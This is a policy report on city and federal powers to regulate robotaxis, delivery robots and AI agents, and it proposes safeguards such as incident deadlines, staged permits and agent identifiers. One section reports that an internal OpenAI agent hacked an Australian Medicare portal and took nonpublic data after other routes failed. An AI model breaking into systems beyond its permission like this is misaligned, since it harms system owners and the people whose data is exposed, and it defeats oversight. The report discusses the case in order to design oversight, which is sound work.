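Once NHTSA has a safety standard for an aspect of a vehicle's performance, such as its brakes, federal law requires any state or local standard for the same aspect to be identical. The law explicitly includes political subdivisions of states, so it applies to cities. But it lets a government require better performance from vehicles it buys for its own use. A city could therefore require stronger brakes on its own driverless buses, though not on Waymo's cars.

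There is no federal standard for driving software yet, so this rule does not prevent a city from regulating how well a robotaxi recognizes a fire engine. State law is usually the obstacle. If NHTSA issues the performance standards that NACTO and many cities have asked for, cities will gain a safety test but lose the power to set a different one. This would be a good trade for most cities, because few can test a driverless car themselves. But it would matter a great deal whether the standard covered stalled cars as well as crashes.

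Courts can also find a conflict with federal law when federal regulators deliberately leave a choice open. In 2000 the US Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over a car without an airbag because federal rules had allowed carmakers to choose among several kinds of restraint while airbags came into wider use. A future federal standard that let companies choose how their cars respond to a blackout could therefore limit local rules without mentioning them.

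### Vehicle bills in Congress

The main bill on robotaxis, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would require manufacturers to write a safety case, as California now does. In return, no state or city could prohibit "in whole or in part" the sale of a driverless vehicle that has one, or its introduction into interstate commerce. The bill would not override traffic laws, general consumer protection laws, or rules on congestion management, insurance, and inspections. It does not mention zoning or procurement, but rules on these would probably remain in force because they do not normally prohibit the sale of a vehicle.

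It is less clear whether a city could still restrict the cars once they are on its streets. The law firm Sidley reads the clause as barring state and local governments from restricting vehicles that have a valid safety case (*Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). On that reading, a company could challenge the Minneapolis monitor rule as a partial ban. The city would answer that the bill protects only the right to make and sell the cars, and that a fleet cap in particular is a way of managing congestion. A substitute text offered in February would have helped cities by preserving rules on a vehicle's operation that are unrelated to the design, construction or performance of its driving system. But this wording would again raise the question of what counts as performance.

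The bill's effect on local data is clearer. Cities could not require manufacturers to report serious crashes to them, such as those involving a death, a deployed airbag or a towed vehicle. If state law allowed, they could still require a report when a car blocks a fire station without hitting anything, because that is not a crash. Local transportation agencies could get data from a new national repository. Companies would report their total mileage each quarter, but the bill would not require them to break it down by city.

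A House panel approved the bill 12–11 in February 2026. Representative Debbie Dingell, a Democratic cosponsor, withdrew her support and voted no but still expected an eventual agreement, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Waymo's industry association backed the bill and unions opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

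Another House committee had more success with a narrower plan. In May it voted 62–2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transportation bill that includes rules for driverless commercial vehicles. According to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), the bill would apply existing federal preemption of state truck-safety laws to driverless trucks and require a human on board when a vehicle carries hazardous materials or mainly children. Under federal law, commercial motor vehicles are mostly heavy trucks and buses, so the bill would not cover an ordinary robotaxi with four or five seats.

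Democrats won the House in November, but this may not change the transportation bill much. Rick Larsen, the likely committee chair, has said he will not start from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Advocates want a new bill with more money for transit and stronger safety rules. If they do not become law before the current Congress ends in January, both bills will lapse and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

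Federal legislation could also help cities. In July 2026 San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, endorsed a bill by Representative Kevin Mullin on how driverless cars deal with first responders, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). San Francisco cannot write such rules itself, so it loses little power if Congress does.

### Federal limits on state and city AI laws

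General AI bills could affect many more city rules. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state and local laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Its definition of an automated decision system closely resembled the one in New York's hiring law, which would have been an obvious target, and San Francisco's rent-setting ban probably would have been another. A city's rules for its own staff would have been safer, because the moratorium covered systems "entered into interstate commerce".

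The Senate tied the moratorium to federal funds for broadband and AI infrastructure, then voted 99–1 on July 1, 2025, to remove it from the bill. The vote did not settle whether Congress should preempt AI laws, because some senators may have objected mainly to a long ban without federal rules to replace the laws it blocked.

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. The order also threatened states with the loss of some federal grants. It is about state laws, and it cannot cancel any state or city law by itself. To overturn New York City's hiring law, the federal government would have to persuade a court that the law violated the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

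The order also called for a legislative proposal to Congress that would not preempt state laws on child safety, most state laws on data center infrastructure, or state rules on the government's own purchase and use of AI. If Congress extended those exceptions to cities, they would protect Amsterdam-style registers and contract terms and many zoning decisions about data centers, but not city rules for private employers and landlords.

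In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the preempted laws as those related to AI development. A clause limited to development might not preempt Local Law 144, which regulates how employers use a tool. Bans on rent-setting software are more exposed because some also prohibit selling it, and a vendor could argue that a sales ban determines how it builds its product.

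By late September, Congress seemed unlikely to pass any AI legislation before the elections except a measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Cities that regulate private software still face little federal preemption, but a vendor deciding whether to comply or sue has reason to wait for the next Congress.

### What the patchwork costs

Senator Ted Cruz has argued that inconsistent state laws have slowed the adoption of driverless cars (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz*). In February 2026, the head of the industry's association also asked senators for a national framework (Farrah, *Hit the Road, Mac*, 2026). Their argument is mainly about differences between states. No published study seems to have measured how much differences between city rules cost a robotaxi company.

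One reason is that companies have rarely faced such differences. California, Texas and Florida bar cities from making most robotaxi rules, so the feared patchwork of city laws hardly exists there. China has more experience with city permits, but Chinese companies do not seem to have published what those permits cost them.

The best-known estimates of what businesses spend to comply with a patchwork of differing rules concern privacy law. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation estimated that 50 different state privacy laws could cost businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year in states other than their own. This was a projection rather than a record of actual spending. It also has little bearing on a city's pickup fee, which does not require a company to redesign anything.

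Approval can be slow under uniform rules too. California has a single statewide licensing process, yet its utilities commission took between 42 and 241 days to decide on Waymo's four applications. A company may lose more from one slow regulator than from several quick ones, though needing permits from dozens of cities would make it more likely to encounter a slow one.

The cost of differing rules depends heavily on what the rules require. Suppose 30 cities each want a monthly report on stalled cars in their own format, and each report takes ten hours of work at $100 an hour. The company would spend $360,000 a year. If the state required one format, the first report each month might still take ten hours, but each of the others might take only one. The yearly cost would then fall to $46,800, or about $16 per car for a company with 3,000 cars, compared with $117,000 per car for the monitors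 in the earlier example.

A fair test would compare similar cities under different rules. Researchers could record how many hours companies spend on permits and reports, how long they wait to start service, and whether they have to change their software. They should also survey companies that stayed away, because a study of only those that came would miss the most burdensome rules.

### Whether a state minimum would be enough

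A state minimum that cities could exceed would only partly meet the industry's objection. A single statewide safety test and data format would remove much of the duplicated work, but one city could still require a monitor and another could require different sensors.

States could avoid this by making their rules final on how the car is built and drives, while setting only minimum rules for how a fleet uses the street. Cities could then charge for curb space, close roads during events and require reports on stalled cars. These rules would not require a different car in each city. A similar division makes sense for delivery robots.

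Fleet caps are the hardest case because their effect depends on the number. A cap of 1,000 cars might be a sensible way to limit traffic, but a cap of five would amount to a ban, because no company could cover the cost of a depot and staff. A state could let cities set caps only above a certain level, for example one robotaxi for every 1,000 residents. Minneapolis would then have to allow about 430 cars before it could refuse any more.

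## Whether city rules could govern more capable AI agents

A city can regulate local firms that use AI agents, machines on its streets that agents control, and agents it buys for its own departments. It can rarely regulate the developer of the underlying model, the general AI system on which other companies build their products. Existing city rules would cover part of what more capable agents do, but most are designed for software that advises a person, changes slowly and fails one copy at a time.

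Suppose an employer in Manhattan rents an AI hiring agent from a startup in Texas, which built it on a model from a company in California. New York City can fine the employer and refuse to buy the startup's products for its own departments. It has almost no way to make the California company test the model or explain how the model was trained.

### An agent that recruits

Imagine that this agent searches online profiles for people who might suit a job, invites some of them to apply, interviews the applicants and rejects most of them. New York's hiring law would cover only some of these steps:

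| Step | Does the law cover it? |
|---|---|
| Choosing whom to invite | No, because nobody has applied yet |
| Interviewing applicants and summarizing their answers | Probably not, unless the agent also scores, classifies or recommends them |
| Ranking applicants for a recruiter | Only if the ranking carries enough weight in the decision |
| Rejecting applicants by itself | Yes |

The law applies more clearly to the last step, rejecting applicants, than to most current hiring software. An employer that lets an agent reject people cannot claim that the agent's output is only one factor among several. Even if a recruiter had to click "approve" on each rejection, the law would still apply if the recruiter relied only on the agent's output.

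The gap at the beginning is more serious. If women are selected at 90% of the rate for men at each of three stages (invitation, interview and final selection), each stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the combined ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73, which is below the rule's 0.8 threshold. An audit of the final stage alone would report 0.90.

Different companies may also supply different parts of the system. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, argue that a program that extracts information from résumés may show no bias by itself but contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with a particular ranking program and cutoff. They reviewed research and laws but did not test products, so they show how this could happen but not how often. New York requires an audit of "the tool" but does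 not make clear which parts of such a system count. Because the law binds only employers, a vendor can cite trade secrets and refuse to take part in an audit.

Frequent updates can also make an audit out of date. The law requires an audit every year, but Sharma and Molamohammadi found no guidance on whether smaller changes to a tool require a new audit. If the vendor changes the model every month, an audit finished in January covers none of the versions that applicants encounter from February onward.

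A yearly average can also hide a faulty version of an agent. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply each month, and the agent always selects half the men. It selects half the women for eleven months, but a faulty update reduces that to a quarter in the twelfth. The ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.50 for that month but 0.96 for the year.

A better rule would require the vendor to run each new version on the same past applications before releasing it, and to compare its results with the old version's. With 2,000 applications, a fall in the women's ratio from 0.95 to 0.75 would be obvious before the new version had rejected anyone. This would work well for résumés but less well for interviews, because a new version might ask questions that past applicants never answered.

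### An agent that handles permits or benefits

New York has already tried a much simpler system, the MyCity chatbot, which Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched in fall 2023 to help business owners find city rules. When reporters tested it in 2024, it gave answers that could lead businesses to break the law, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). For example, it suggested that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could reject tenants with Section 8 vouchers (federal rent subsidies). It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

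The city left the chatbot running, Offenhartz reported in April 2024 (*New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses*). Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, had earlier said that government could not "lose that kind of trust even one time" (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active despite widespread evidence*, 2024). Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the decision to keep it online "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU, *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*). City staff corrected some answers, seemed to limit which questions the chatbot would answer, and warned users not to treat its replies as legal advice.

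The city shut the chatbot down in early February 2026, about 22 months after reporters exposed the errors. Mayor Zohran Mamdani had called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the news coverage and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. Journalism and a budget gap therefore did more to end it than any formal oversight. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the city had spent $100 million on the wider MyCity project and managed it poorly. Mamdani's administration has since begun to adopt other AI tools, according to City & State New York's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

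The city's list of algorithmic tools gives the chatbot's purpose, vendors and model and notes that the city retired it, but omits its wrong answers. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation labels the chatbot "fully autonomous", the same label it gives to Google Translate and automatic Zoom captions. The office's guidance also applies that label to a chatbot that approves permits without staff review. A resident could not tell from the label whether a mistake would garble a caption or leave someone without a permit.

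None of the 18 items that agencies must report covers an agent's permissions, the other software it can use, or the records it keeps of its actions. An entry for a permit agent would need at least these details:

| Item | Example of a useful entry |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Can approve outdoor dining permits, but must send every refusal to an employee |
| Tools | Can search property records and email applicants, but cannot issue refunds |
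| Logs | The city keeps a record of every document read and every action taken for three years |
| Model version | Name of the model, date of the last change and date of the last test |
| Results | 9,000 decisions last year, of which staff reversed 120 |

Logs matter most when someone challenges a decision. If the agent rejected a permit because it misread a floor plan, the log should show which plan it opened and what it recorded. An explanation the model writes afterward is a poor substitute because it may not match what the agent did. The public entry should only summarize the logs, since they contain personal information and could help attackers. New York's new oversight office could inspect the full logs if it gets enough staff.

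Better records are especially important because a permit agent can do more harm than a chatbot. MyCity's bad advice hurt people only if someone followed it. An agent that decided 200 applications each working day and got 2% wrong would make four mistakes a day. The city kept MyCity running for 22 months after learning of its errors, and in that time the agent would make about 1,800 mistakes.

### Robots that share one model

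Current delivery robots do one job, but a general-purpose robot might carry parcels in the morning and pick up litter in the afternoon. If 500 of them run the same model, one fault could stop them all, much as a blackout stalled Waymo's cars in San Francisco. They could also all make the same mistake, such as treating a temporary barrier as an open path.

Under Los Angeles's two-hour deadline for removing broken robots, a company whose crews can collect 40 robots an hour could clear 80 in time. If all 500 stopped at once, the last would wait twelve and a half hours. A city could therefore tie the size of the fleet to the company's ability to clear it:

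largest fleet = robots that crews can collect per hour × hours allowed

A company that wanted more than 80 robots would have to hire more crews or prove that its robots can move out of the way without contacting a remote office. The permit would also have to define a safe stop for each task, because a robot carrying a parcel can usually stop at the edge of the sidewalk, but one helping a person down stairs cannot simply stop where it is.

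The permit should also require the company to roll out software updates gradually. If a faulty update makes each robot fail once every ten days, installing it on 20 robots would cause about 14 failures in a week, while installing it on all 500 would cause about 350. A week's trial would not reveal a fault that appears only in a blackout, so the city should also ask for a drill in which the company cuts a group of robots off from the network.

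A limit on each company's fleet may not be enough if several companies use the same model. If ten companies each ran 75 robots on one model, all 750 might fail together. The city would need to ask every applicant which model and remote computing service its robots depend on, then set a combined limit for fleets that share them. A company might consider this information confidential, but the city could use it without publishing it.

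No city seems to have issued a permit with all these conditions. State law could limit cities' power to issue one, as it does for robotaxis. But many state laws define delivery robots as machines that carry goods, so a robot that does other work might fall outside them. That could give cities more freedom to set conditions until legislatures act.

### Safeguards that cities have tried and those still on paper

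Governments have used versions of the main safeguards, mostly on vehicles or simpler software. There is much less experience of applying them to agents that work online:

| Safeguard | Already in use | Untested or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Robotaxi companies report crashes and stuck cars to regulators | A city deadline for reporting harm by software agents |
| Staged permits | San Francisco's airport permit for Waymo | Permits that expand an office agent's powers as it proves reliable |
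| Suspension | New York shut down its own chatbot; California took Waymo off freeways | A city order that stops a private firm's agent |
| Identifiers | Signs on Los Angeles delivery robots | A code that links a software agent to its operator |
| Shared contract terms | Templates from a coalition of public agencies | Common limits on an agent's permissions and updates |

#### Incident reports and the Medicare breach

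In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government released. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get nonpublic data from another Australian agency, the agent hacked the portal and retrieved both public and nonpublic data. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said officials did not believe the agent had accessed any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

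The breach happened on June 19. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On September 10, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

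A reporting deadline would have removed part of this delay. The US federal government has proposed a contract clause that would require contractors to report AI incidents within 72 hours, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government*. If OpenAI had been under a similar rule, with the 72 hours starting on August 12, Services Australia would have known by August 15, 26 days earlier than it did. But OpenAI may have taken as long as 54 days to notice the breach, and to shorten that time it would have had to check its agents' logs sooner. Governments also need a contact point where someone reads urgent reports at night and on weekends.

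The duty would have to come from a law that covers any company whose agent enters a government system without permission. A contract would not have been enough, because the agent was not working for Services Australia. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes a proposal that would make organizations disclose quickly when they suffer breaches involving government identifiers, but it might not cover a company whose agent broke into someone else's computer. A city could try to pass a broader rule, but would have trouble enforcing it against a developer in another state or country.

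Cities can do more about their own systems. San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, treats false information from an AI system as an incident and covers "near harm", when luck or another outside factor prevents an injury or loss. Staff, contractors and residents can all report problems. The agency rates each incident's risk at one of three levels and pauses affected systems while it looks for the cause. Under this plan, MyCity's wrong answers would have been a reason to take it offline in 2024. But the plan sets no deadline for vendors to report incidents and covers only systems used by the agency or on its behalf.

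#### Staged permits and suspension

New York's four autonomy labels could serve as stages for a city's own agents. An agent that handles permits might start as "informative", giving staff advice they can ignore. At the "supervised" stage, it would need an employee's permission to act. A "monitored" agent would act unless an employee overrode it, and a "fully autonomous" one would act alone. The agent would move up or down according to its performance, as in San Francisco's five-stage proposal for robotaxis.

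A city may struggle to gather enough evidence about an AI agent before the vendor changes the model. If staff check n decisions and find no serious errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 3 ÷ n. To show that an agent makes fewer than one serious error in 1,000 decisions, they would have to check 3,000 decisions and find none. A city that handles 500 permits a month would need six months to do this. If the vendor replaced the model every month, the city would never have enough evidence about any one version. The city could require the vendor to keep one version for six months, but it would have to allow urgent security fixes.

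A city already has the power to suspend its own agents, but MyCity shows that officials may not use it. Clear triggers would help, such as an automatic pause when staff reverse more than 3% of decisions in a week. The city would also need employees who can take over the work. If it had dismissed its permit reviewers, officials might leave a faulty agent running because the city could not issue permits without it. Private agents are harder to stop. New York can fine an employer, but it could not order the developer to switch off the underlying model.

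#### Identifiers for agents

An agent identifier would be a code that websites and officials could use to identify the company responsible for an agent, much as a license plate links a car to its owner. A city could start with its own services by requiring any agent that applies for a permit on someone's behalf to identify its operator. If one operator's agent filed 5,000 applications with invented addresses, staff could contact the operator and block the agent without blocking other applicants.

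Identifiers would work badly against people who want to hide, because those people could leave the code out or copy another company's. They are more useful for tracing mistakes by companies that intend to obey the law. In the Medicare case, a code that OpenAI's network added to all its agents' traffic might have let Services Australia trace the activity in June, if anyone had checked the portal's records. The network would have to add the code because an agent could remove an identifier it controlled.

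#### Shared contract terms

The GovAI Coalition began in 2023, when companies hesitated to tell San José how their products handled privacy and data. About 50 agencies attended its first meeting that November, according to its *Government AI Coalition* page. Macasero's *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* reports that the coalition has since grown to more than 3,000 members from at least 900 agencies, including some in Canada, Britain and Spain.

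The GovAI Coalition's main tools are a fact sheet and a set of standard contract clauses. In the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, a vendor describes its product's purpose, training data, settings and other features. The clauses require the vendor to keep this information accurate, explain how the system produces its results and show that it manages bias. To show why this is necessary, Doty, who works for San José, and a coauthor cite a vendor that refused to tell an agency how accurate its translation software was, although the agency needed the figure to compare bids.

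The coalition's growth shows that governments want these documents, but it does not show that vendors behave differently. Better evidence would be the number of vendors that accept the clauses unchanged, and cases in which an agency enforced one. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* reports that some officials said vendors had refused to let their cities opt out of new AI features. If the product were an agent, a vendor's update could give it the power to send payments, and the city might be unable to refuse the change.

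California's state contracts offer a partial model. The California Department of General Services' *Generative AI ITGP* requires a contractor to notify the state if it supplies generative AI that it had not previously reported. A city could extend this to agents by requiring vendors to give notice and get consent before adding a tool or permission. It should settle these terms before signing, because some government AI contracts last a decade or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists. However, Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail.

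### Staff, secrecy, relocation and wider risks

Most cities do not have the staff to supervise agents that change constantly. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) allows a new review when a product's version changes, but acknowledges that public agencies often have few people and little money. If a city used 40 agents that each changed monthly, and each review took ten hours, the reviews would take 4,800 hours a year, more than two full-time jobs. States may not be able to help much. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reports that many of their new AI officials lack staff, funding and authority.

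Outside guidance can make the work easier. In September 2026 the Urban Institute, a research organization, published advice on AI agents for state and local governments (Levinson, 2026, *Urban Institute releases guidance for state and local agentic AI adoption*). Georgia followed in November with a guide for cities and counties, especially those without AI teams (Quinlan, 2026, *Georgia Technology Authority unveils AI playbook for state’s local governments*). Someone still has to test the products, but cities could divide this work, with one testing a permit agent's basic accuracy and the others checking only their own rules and settings.

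Secrecy is a smaller obstacle when the city is the customer. New York's entry for MyCity describes the training data as proprietary, but officials could have discovered the chatbot's wrong answers about tips without those data, by asking it the questions that business owners ask most often and checking the replies against the law. The city can't test a private employer's hiring agent this way, because it has neither the applicants' records nor access to the software.

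A company can easily move an agent to computers outside the city, but the city would still control access to its sidewalks and permits. An employer hiring for jobs in Manhattan also has to follow New York's hiring rules wherever its software runs. Cities would have more trouble regulating services with no local office, such as an agent that gives tenants legal advice from another country. A city might have a valid claim against the agent's operator but be unable to collect a fine.

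The hardest objection to answer is that the most dangerous agents could cause harm far beyond any city. Local officials cannot judge whether a new model could help someone attack a national power grid or make a biological weapon, and a fine after the attack would be almost useless. The Medicare agent was an unreleased internal system at OpenAI, so a city's permit or contract rules would not have applied to it. National governments have to set and enforce the rules for developing such models.

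A city can still prepare for the local consequences. San José's plan calls for at least one practice exercise a year and a backup for critical services that depend on AI. An exercise could test whether the city can dispatch ambulances, pay benefits and issue urgent permits for three days without any outside AI system.
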